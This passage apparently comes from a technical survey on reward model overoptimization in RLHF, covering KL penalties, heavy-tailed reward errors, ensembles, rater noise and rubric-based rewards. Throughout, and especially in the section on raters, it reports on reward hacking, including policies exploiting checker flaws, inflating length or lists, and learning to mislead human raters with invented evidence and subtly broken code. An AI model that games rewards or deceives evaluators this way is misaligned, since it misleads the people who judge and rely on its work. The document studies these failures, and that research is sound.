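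The loss here is measured relative to a policy trained on the gold reward under the same penalty. In this limit, the reward model's error and the penalty's effect multiply, so a stronger penalty makes a given reduction in error worth less. Accuracy and regularization therefore look like substitutes by this measure. However, a huge penalty brings the loss to zero because neither policy learns anything, so a small loss doesn't show that the policy is good.

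A KL penalty seems clearly useful against one type of error. Suppose raters compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding M to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting M from the score of every refusal leaves the score gap within each compared pair unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that M can therefore be arbitrarily large while the Bradley-Terry loss stays at its minimum. This shift multiplies the policy's odds of helping over refusing by e^(2M/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With M = 1, that factor is about 7 at λ = 1, 55 at λ = 0.5, and almost 500 million at λ = 0.1. More comparisons of the same sort would not correct the error, but a strong penalty keeps the policy near the starting model's balance between helping and refusing.

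### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose the gold reward of the starting model's outputs is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance s². The factor e^((gold + error)/λ) equals e^(gold/λ) times e^(error/λ). Because the error is independent of the gold reward, e^(error/λ) doesn't change the distribution of the gold reward. Multiplying a normal density by e^(gold/λ) raises its mean by the variance divided by λ, so the average gold reward rises by 1/λ regardless of the size of the error.

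The loss in Proposition 3 is therefore zero for every s and every λ. The cancellation also works for non-normal distributions, as long as the averages are finite. So the size of the error and the strength of the penalty do not by themselves determine how much gold reward a proxy loses.

The reward model's error increases the policy's KL divergence from the starting model to (1 + s²)/(2λ²) nats, because the policy is partly optimized for noise. If the divergence is fixed at K nats, the gold reward rises by √(2K/(1 + s²)).

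| | Fixed penalty, λ = 0.5 | Fixed budget, K = 8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Gold gain 2, using 2 nats | Gold gain 4 |
| Error variance 3 | Gold gain 2, using 8 nats | Gold gain 2 |

Training on the inaccurate proxy takes four times as much KL divergence to get the same gain in gold reward. The extra divergence matters because it is also a rough measure of how much general ability the starting model could lose in training, a loss that both the proxy and gold rewards may miss.

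Whether reward model accuracy interacts with optimization depends on what the developer holds fixed. At a fixed KL penalty coefficient λ, removing the reward model's error adds nothing to the gold reward, so there is no interaction. If the developer instead fixes a KL budget of 2 nats and the error variance is 3, the gain in gold reward is 1. Quadrupling the budget or removing the error raises the gain to 2, and doing both raises it to 4. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = +1, so accuracy and a larger budget are complements. This interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale, because each change doubles the gain with or without the other.

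In this example, a stronger penalty can't make up for the reward model's inaccuracy, because it always lowers the gold reward. A developer who cares only about gold reward should weaken the penalty and let the policy move further from its starting point.

### Errors related to quality

If the error has covariance c with the gold reward, the gold gain at a fixed penalty becomes (1 + c)/λ. A positive c means the proxy exaggerates real differences in quality, and a negative c means it tends to overrate bad outputs.

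The gold reward then falls only if c is below −1. Since c can't be below −s, this can happen only if the error varies more than quality does. Even then, the gold reward may rise, depending on how the error is related to quality. With an error variance of 4 and λ = 1, it rises by 1 if the two are unrelated and falls by 0.5 if c is −1.5. At a fixed budget, the gain is √(2K) times the correlation between proxy and gold, so a developer would learn more from that correlation than from the average size of the errors.

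In the normal model, gold reward still has no peak. If c is above −1, gold reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so having no penalty is best. If c is below −1, any weakening lowers it, so an infinite penalty is best.

A moderate penalty can be best only if the relation between proxy and gold changes as the policy moves. In the exact solution, as 1/λ increases, the gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of proxy and gold among the *current* policy's outputs. The gold reward peaks where that covariance reaches zero. A reward model that favors length, as in the earlier example, could cause the relation to change in this way. A developer could watch for the peak by having careful raters score a sample of the policy's current outputs, although small samples would give noisy estimates.

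The theory is weakest on systematic errors in reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that errors average out across reward models, and they leave systematic bias to future work.

### What the penalty did in training

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of PPO runs, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. Increasing the penalty had an effect like stopping the training early, because the policy settled closer to its starting point but the gold reward at any given distance from that point didn't measurably change.

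The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance from the starting model. This widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, and the team set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from the starting model. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but Gao and colleagues don't know why. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that developers choose before training. It also comes from a single setup, so it may not hold in others.

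Early stopping can still help a lot when the gold reward has already started to fall. In the illustrative best-of-n curves used earlier, moving back from d = 8 to the worse reward model's peak raises the gold reward by 0.9, about 28% of the 3.2 gained by switching to the better reward model. But stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is, and we can't find that from the proxy reward.

Real training also falls well short of the exact solution. On a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated that the highest possible reward gain within about 9 nats of KL was 2.76. Best-of-n reached 2.72, but the best PPO run reached only 2.08. The best run with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, reached 2.12. These gains are measured on the reward the methods optimized, so errors in the reward model can't explain the shortfall. Much of the KL in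 PPO and GRPO seems to come from changes that don't raise the reward. A formula for how λ affects the ideal policy may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects a trained one.

DPO builds the KL penalty into its loss, but it also overoptimizes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used seven penalty settings and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates generally rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. With weak penalties, win rates usually peaked after training on only a quarter of the data, then fell while the KL divergence kept growing.

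The same penalty setting also restrained some models much more than others. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers, kept models closer to their starting points, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimization. A coefficient that worked for one model or method may therefore not restrain another equally well.

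A tight penalty may even change what the model learns. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of an answer better predicted how much training had changed its probability when the KL budget was tighter, and when the model was smaller. They hypothesize that a model with limited room to change relies more on simple features of the data. If that's right, a strong penalty makes the policy change less, but more of that change is toward features like length, which are among the easiest to exploit.

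### Errors with heavy tails

The normal model assumes that extreme errors are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the errors are heavy-tailed, even a very strong KL penalty offers no guarantee.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, while being no better than that model. These policies very occasionally produce outputs that the reward model enormously overrates.

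Suppose the starting model's outputs exceed a proxy reward of t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. A new policy picks one large t, raises that probability to 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. Outputs above t have an average reward of 1.5t, so the policy's average reward rises by about 1.5 for any large t. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.08 nats when t is 100 and 0.0017 nats when t is 10,000. If the starting model's rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, the same rise would require at least 1.1 nats. When t is 10,000, raising the probability of outputs above t another tenfold, to 1/1,000, brings the total rise to about 15 and the KL divergence to 0.02 nats.

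Increasing λ doesn't solve this, because the reward can grow without limit while the penalty stays negligible. True quality can hardly improve if it is light-tailed, since the policy almost always behaves like the starting model.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. However, a cap has a drawback if true value is heavy-tailed, as it is for a stock-trading agent whose rare huge gains and losses matter most.

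Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but were ambiguous on random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

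Their positive result agrees with the normal example. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. OpenAI's gold rewards fell, so at least one of those conditions must have failed there. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably failed, although they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

The paper also shows that it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy makes errors with variance 4 on outputs of middling quality (between −1 and 1) and none on the rest. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores makes average quality level off instead of growing. The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.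 A reward model could therefore look unbiased in every test and still stop being useful under strong optimization.

### Rewards checked by rule

Since 2025, several teams have dropped the KL penalty when training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Here a more accurate reward seems to replace the penalty, because a program that compares a final answer with the correct one makes far fewer errors than a learned reward model.

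*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a rule-based checker removes the need for a KL penalty, because its reliability, unlike a learned reward model's, isn't limited to outputs near those it was trained on. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the starting model alongside the policy. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops it too, but because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. That reason would apply even if the checker were mediocre.

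Other teams kept the penalty. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used it in long training runs with rewards that programs could mostly check. They argue that it keeps training stable and outputs varied when the starting model already reasons well. They also periodically reset the reference model to a recent version of the policy so that the penalty doesn't halt learning. In its 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek favors adjusting the penalty by domain and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

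The exact solution suggests why dropping a small KL penalty may show little about the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time, and a perfect checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.1, the ideal policy succeeds more than 99.9% of the time and has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from the starting model, so removing the penalty would barely improve its success rate.

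A small penalty matters more if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of the starting model's outputs are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass the check. Under a small penalty, the optimal policy keeps this ratio of 10 to 1 and is right about 91% of the time. Without a penalty, a policy that only exploits the flaw in the checker gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, and which of the two emerges depends on the details of training. It would therefore be a mistake to drop the penalty just because the checker is a program, without testing how often wrong answers pass.

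Showing that a more accurate reward can replace the KL penalty would require training on the same problems with a checker and with a learned reward model, each with and without the penalty. The four reports don't make that comparison. They show that developers can often omit the penalty on checkable problems, for several reasons that are hard to separate. Checkable rewards also have a fixed maximum, which rules out the heavy-tail problem even if the checker often makes mistakes.

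### Restraint aimed at the reward model's weak spots

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, whether or not the reward model is accurate on the resulting responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy's response supported if the reward model's training data makes every token in it plausible at that point. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58.1% of those between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%.

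BSPO gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. In experiments, its gold reward kept rising at KL distances where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to overoptimize. This suggests that distance from the starting model only roughly indicates where a reward model fails, so a KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from those failures also keeps it from good outputs.

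*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) traces overoptimization to a related flaw, which is that both DPO and ordinary RLHF treat the estimated reward as exact. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 1.05, give or take 0.5, and another has 1.00, give or take 0.05. If the starting model finds them equally likely, a KL penalty of any strength leaves the first, less certain answer more likely than the second. Using the low end of each range, 0.55 and 0.95, reverses the order, and with a KL penalty of strength λ = 0.1 the second answer becomes about 55 times as likely as the first. The paper's method keeps the KL term and approximates this caution by training several policies on separate parts of the data and favoring answers to which all of them give a reasonable probability.

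Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether a KL penalty is still useful alongside more targeted restraint. Their method, SignCert-PO, compares each answer's score with the average score for answers to the same prompt. It calculates the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the answer's score across that average, which would flip the direction of the training update. It gives less weight to answers that need only a small change, and reverses the update for the most fragile ones.

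On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary training with a KL penalty of 0.01 won 21% of comparisons with human-written summaries, while SignCert-PO with the same penalty won 60%. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would not have closed the gap in gold reward. But when Ono and colleagues cut the penalty to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. They call SignCert-PO and the KL penalty complementary, and this seems right in the strict sense too, since SignCert-PO helped much more with the larger penalty than with the smaller one.

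The SignCert-PO experiments also varied the quality of the reward model by training it on different amounts of preference data. SignCert-PO helped most with the smallest dataset, 116,000 pairs, and its advantage shrank as the data grew. More data and this kind of restraint therefore look like substitutes. The results across model sizes are less consistent. SignCert-PO added 39 percentage points for the smaller Pythia model and about 8 for the larger one, but changed the Qwen results by only about one point in either direction. Those comparisons increased the size of the policy and the reward model together and also changed the gold model, so the experiment with different amounts of data is better evidence. In that experiment, however, the reward models began to overfit beyond a million pairs and both methods got worse.

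## Can a larger reward model, or several of them, make up for unreliable raters?

The labels in most gold-model experiments are never wrong, but human raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 figures of about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among the labelers who supplied OpenAI's training data for instruction following. Random choices would produce 50% agreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives 60 to 75% as the typical range for agreement between raters.

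We can infer little about raters' accuracy from how often they agree without further assumptions. If every comparison had a right answer and two raters each found it independently with probability p, they would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². OpenAI's 73% agreement would then imply that each labeler was right about 84% of the time. Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers would imply that the workers were right about 75% of the time if the researchers were equally accurate, but only 63% of the time if the researchers were always right.

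Raters sometimes disagree without either being wrong. In one pair from Anthropic's data, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both answers just ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind, so a rater could pick either one without making a mistake.

### Random and systematic errors

Raters' errors are random if each rater makes them independently, as when someone misreads an answer. They are systematic if most raters make the same ones, such as preferring the confident list of twelve causes in the bread example. Taking a majority vote removes random errors but entrenches systematic ones.

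Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time. In the first row below, every comparison is equally hard. In the second, a fifth of the comparisons are misleading because the worse answer looks better. Raters are right on 30% of those and 80% of the rest, so their overall accuracy is still 70%.

| Accuracy of a majority vote | 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons equally hard | 70% | 84% | 98% |
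| A fifth of comparisons misleading | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| The misleading comparisons alone | 30% | 16% | 2% |

Two raters would agree 58% of the time in the first case and 66% in the second. A laboratory that chose the raters who agree most often would therefore pick the second group, whose errors it can't remove by averaging.

Whether better raters and more votes are substitutes or complements also depends on the kind of error. In the first case, they are substitutes: raising each rater's accuracy from 70% to 80% cuts the gain from using 25 raters from 28 percentage points to 20, an interaction of about −8 points. In the second case, they are complements: if training raises accuracy on the misleading comparisons from 30% to 60%, the gain from using 25 raters grows from 10 points to 21, an interaction of about +11. More votes help on the misleading comparisons only when the typical rater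 is right more than half the time.

Few developers pay for 25 labels per comparison, but a reward model has a similar effect because it pools judgments across many comparisons that resemble each other. As in the bread example, random errors shrink the fitted reward gap without changing which answer scores higher. If careful raters would all prefer one answer, the gap is about 1.1 when 25% of the labels are wrong and 0.6 when 35% are wrong. Finding the better answer with the same confidence takes roughly three times as many labels at the 35% error rate as at 25%.

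But if 60% of raters prefer the bad list of causes, the fitted gap is −0.4. More labels only make that estimate more precise, and a larger reward model can learn in more detail which kinds of list fool people. So a better reward model can offset random rating errors, but it reproduces systematic ones more faithfully.

### Finding wrong labels with reward models

Wang and colleagues showed that reward models can even identify many of the labels that raters got wrong. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

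They then asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. Reward models trained only on the pairs in the bottom fifth did worse than guessing, but flipping the labels on those pairs made them useful training data.

This is good evidence that a reward model can recover from scattered mistakes. But the method looks for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. If most raters share a mistake, the few correct labels will look like errors, and flipping them would make the data worse. GPT-4's agreement doesn't establish which labels are right either, since it may share some of the raters' preferences.

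### Noisy labels, several reward models and a KL penalty

Coste and colleagues varied three layers in one set of experiments. They repeated OpenAI's gold-model design with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but in some runs they randomly flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They also replaced the single proxy with an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines.

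Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and in the order of the data. The team combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, because one model greatly overrates it. The second answer comes out ahead if we use the lowest score (2.5 to 2) or subtract half the variance from the mean (2.5 to 1).

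Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, neither using the ensemble's lowest score nor penalizing variance led to any overoptimization, with or without label noise. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The table shows how much ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models helped, with win rates for the variance penalty.

| Benefit of an ensemble over a single reward model | Accurate labels | 25% of labels wrong |
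|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, increase in final gold score | up to about 30% | up to about 75% |
| Best-of-n, win rate | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| PPO, win rate | 60.2% | 63.0% |

The first row suggests, but doesn't establish, that accurate labels and ensembles are substitutes. Ensembles raised the gold-reward score by 30% when the labels were accurate and by 75% when they were less accurate, but 30% of a high score can be more than 75% of a low one. In gold-reward points, the interaction is negative only if the single model's score with accurate labels is less than 2.5 times its score with less accurate ones. The percentages also depend on where the reward scale puts its zero, which is arbitrary.

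The win rates suggest almost no interaction. They differ by 1 point under best-of-n and 3 points under PPO, which is about as much as the five single reward models vary. The safest reading is that ensembles helped at both noise levels, with weak evidence that they helped more when the labels were noisier.

With PPO, ensembles alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to either cautious method (taking the lowest score or penalizing variance) prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. In the runs with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse.

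A cautious ensemble and a small penalty are complements here for preventing overoptimization, because it took both to prevent it. For final gold reward, a stronger penalty seems to replace some of the ensemble's benefit, since the ensembles' advantage over a single reward model was clearest when the penalty was small. Preventing overoptimization also doesn't always produce the best policy. With noisy labels, the single model got its best final score with a penalty of 0.01, even though it overoptimized at that setting.

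The benefits of ensembles and larger reward models seem to compound. With 25% of labels wrong, the variance-penalized ensemble's best-of-n win rate was 61.3% with 7-million-parameter reward models (a lead of about 80 Elo points), 58.2% with 44 million (about 57 points) and 73.8% with 1.3 billion (about 180 points). The PPO win rates changed much less, at 59.0%, 63.0% and 63.1%. Neither larger reward models nor more training data eliminated the ensembles' advantage.

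Ensembles still improved performance and limited overoptimization under both methods when the team raised the noise to 35%, using the 44-million-parameter reward models and a penalty of 0.01. The ensembles also stayed stable when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Most of the benefit came from the first four members, and a fifth added little.

Validation loss may be a poor way to judge reward models. Among five 44-million-parameter models trained on accurate labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. This conflicts with what researchers at OpenAI suspected, that models with equal loss are equally robust.

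The sample answers have faults that the gold score doesn't capture. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, which is about a dozen miles south of the city, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one and then kept repeating that it was "a major hub". The policies trained on cautious ensembles wrote more normal answers, but one put the airport about 43 miles away and another put it 70 miles east of the city.

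Random flips are also the easiest kind of rater error to correct, because nothing about an answer predicts whether its label is wrong. A policy can't learn to produce answers that raters misjudge if raters misjudge all answers equally often.

### When averaging removes reward errors

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect ensembles to help. Their Theorem 3 assumes that rewards are bounded and that, for every output, the scores from all possible training runs average out to the gold reward. Under these assumptions, training on the average of n independently trained reward models loses some gold reward compared with training on the gold reward itself, but the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

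The proof relies on two facts: averaging n independent errors divides their typical size by √n, and Proposition 4 limits the loss to a multiple of that size. In the earlier example with λ = 1 and a typical error of 0.1, the limit was 0.37. Averaging four reward models would halve that limit, and averaging sixteen would cut it to a quarter.

We can add a systematic error to this example. Suppose every reward model also has an error with a typical size of 0.05 that is the same in all of them. The two kinds combine as √(0.05² + 0.1²/n), which gives these limits on the loss:

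| Reward models averaged | 1 | 4 | 25 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Independent and shared errors | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The shared error barely matters for a single model, but with 25 models it accounts for most of the limit.

The assumption that errors average out is strong. Even random label noise violates it, because wrong labels shrink the fitted reward gaps in every run. This is fairly harmless, since a developer can compensate by lowering λ, as in the bread example. Training each reward model on new comparisons would make the errors more independent, but if the raters all favor confident answers, they would still bias every model the same way.

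The same limit makes reducing error more valuable when the KL penalty is weaker, which fits the ensembles' clearer advantage at small penalties.

### Errors that all the reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models on human preference data, where the raters' errors need not be random. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries, for which the reward models learned from labels of whether one text supports another.

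The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Their scores also diverged further as a policy trained against one of them. So accuracy on the original comparisons was a poor guide to which errors a policy could exploit.

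These differences make averaging useful. In best-of-n tests on Reddit summaries, judged by a larger reward model, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% with the largest single reward models, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger reward model.

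Some forms of reward hacking persisted with every ensemble. In the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data, but roughly 50% of the model's answers after training with an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post. The factual summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

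The exploits seem to have different origins. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization exaggerated this preference. The labels show no preference for lists, so the reward models probably all scored lists higher for some other reason, such as similar pretraining text or the same architecture. Better raters might have helped with length but probably not with lists, unless the developers had them judge the policy's new list-heavy answers.

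These results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles avoided overoptimization with a small KL penalty even though their members shared the same pretraining. This is probably because the errors in their labels were random flips, which leave no consistent mistake for all five reward models to learn, whereas human raters make consistent mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that KL penalties and ensembles work well together, because a better reward model gives more reward at the same distance from the starting policy.

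Another result fits this explanation. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one reward model three separate last layers and used the lowest of the three scores. In a gold-model experiment, this worked about as well as three full reward models and took less memory and training time. Models that share everything except the last layer probably share most of their errors, so the errors of the three full models may not have been much more varied. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also varied small sets of weights inside the model resisted reward hacking better than those that varied only the last layer.

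### How many judges is a panel worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of judges. Suppose J judges (reward models or language models that grade answers) have errors with the same variance and an average pairwise correlation ρ. Averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

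effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In tests, panels of four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent judges, so going from four models to a hundred would help very little.

That estimate may be too pessimistic. Nobody knew the true quality of the answers, so the test used another learned model as the standard. Any random error in that standard looks like an error shared by all the judges, which raises their apparent correlation and lowers the estimated effective number of judges.

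Disagreement within a panel can't reveal errors that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve only 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish them. A penalty on the variance among reward models would therefore not have stopped the shift to lists. Detecting such errors requires outside evidence, such as ratings from careful raters or results from a program that checks answers.

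Shared errors also matter more under stronger optimization. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a system picks the answer with the highest average score out of K, that answer falls short of the best of the K by at most 2√(2v log K) on average, where v is roughly the variance of the averaged error. In this bound, as in the earlier worst-case bound for best-of-n, more varied judges and harder optimization are complements.

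They also had five judges choose the best of 32 answers that a small model gave to each school mathematics problem. The full panel chose a correct answer more often than single judges did, by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the simple mean. The experiment had only 120 test problems and about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger models. A panel also can't choose a correct answer when none of the 32 is correct.

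### Does optimization make raters worse?

So far, we have treated rater accuracy as fixed. But if a reward model learns what persuades raters as well as what is right, training on it may produce answers that raters find harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, recruited on the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

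The policies had 7 billion parameters and were trained with PPO. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, made without time limits, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The programming dataset was too small to train a reward model, so a program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

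| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in approval there isn't due to the model solving different problems.

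With the specific reward, the raters were less accurate than chance by the end of training. If every question were equally hard and raters erred independently, a majority of five would have been right about 63% of the time before training and 34% after it. Under those assumptions, adding raters would have made the majority more accurate before training but less accurate afterward.

The raters weren't careless. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training. The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. One such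 program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3%, and its fault was easier to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers instead of one that imitated human judgment. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused the misleading answers. Accurate judgments and optimization look like complements here, because the same kind of training improved correctness when the reward was accurate but mostly improved persuasion when it was flawed.

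The study used small models and two kinds of task, and its raters had little time. In the reading task, the raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, which suggests the task was close to the limit of what they could judge. Experts with more time might lose less accuracy. The programming reward was also designed to copy the raters' shortcuts, although its scores correlated with the raters' judgments (0.59) almost as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

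If the effect is general, rater accuracy measured on the starting model's outputs will overstate accuracy on the trained model's outputs. The effect would also affect the strategy of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. The simulation of that strategy described earlier used a gold model that labeled each round equally well. Human raters might label each round less accurately than the one before, and an ensemble trained on their judgments would learn the same mistakes.

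## Does a richer elicitation protocol help if the grader is weak?

Developers who worry that graders reward answers for looking right can ask more specific questions than which answer is better. They can spell out what a good answer contains, or have a second model point out flaws before the grader decides. In training, the grader is usually another language model, because people can't grade every output. A richer protocol might make up for a weak grader by giving it easier questions, or it might not help because the grader answers those wrongly too.

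### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric for the bread question might have three criteria:

- names dead yeast as a likely cause (weight 3)
- explains how to test yeast in warm water (weight 2)
- makes a false claim about baking (weight −3)

The verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A common formula then adds up the weights that count in the answer's favor, ignoring minus signs:

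reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

The short yeast answer has both good features and makes no false claim, so it scores (3 + 2 + 3)/8 = 1. If the list of twelve causes also covers dead yeast and the warm-water test, it scores (3 + 2 + 0)/8, or about 0.63, because it still recommends salt to feed the yeast.

This gap of 0.375 trains the policy to prefer the short answer, and it depends on both the rubric and the verifier. If the verifier fails to detect that the claim about salt is false, both answers score 1. If the rubric lacks the third criterion, both score 5/5, however good the verifier is. Neither adding the criterion nor improving the verifier creates a gap alone, so they are complements, with an interaction of 0.375 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +0.375.

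A different improvement to the rubric reverses the sign of the interaction. Suppose the developer replaces "makes a false claim about baking" with "recommends salt to feed the yeast". Even a verifier that knows nothing about baking can check that, so the gap is 0.375 with either verifier. Starting from the vague criterion and the weak verifier, the interaction is 0.375 − 0.375 − 0.375 + 0 = −0.375, so the specific criterion and the better verifier are substitutes. However, somebody has to foresee the error to write the specific criterion.

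### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

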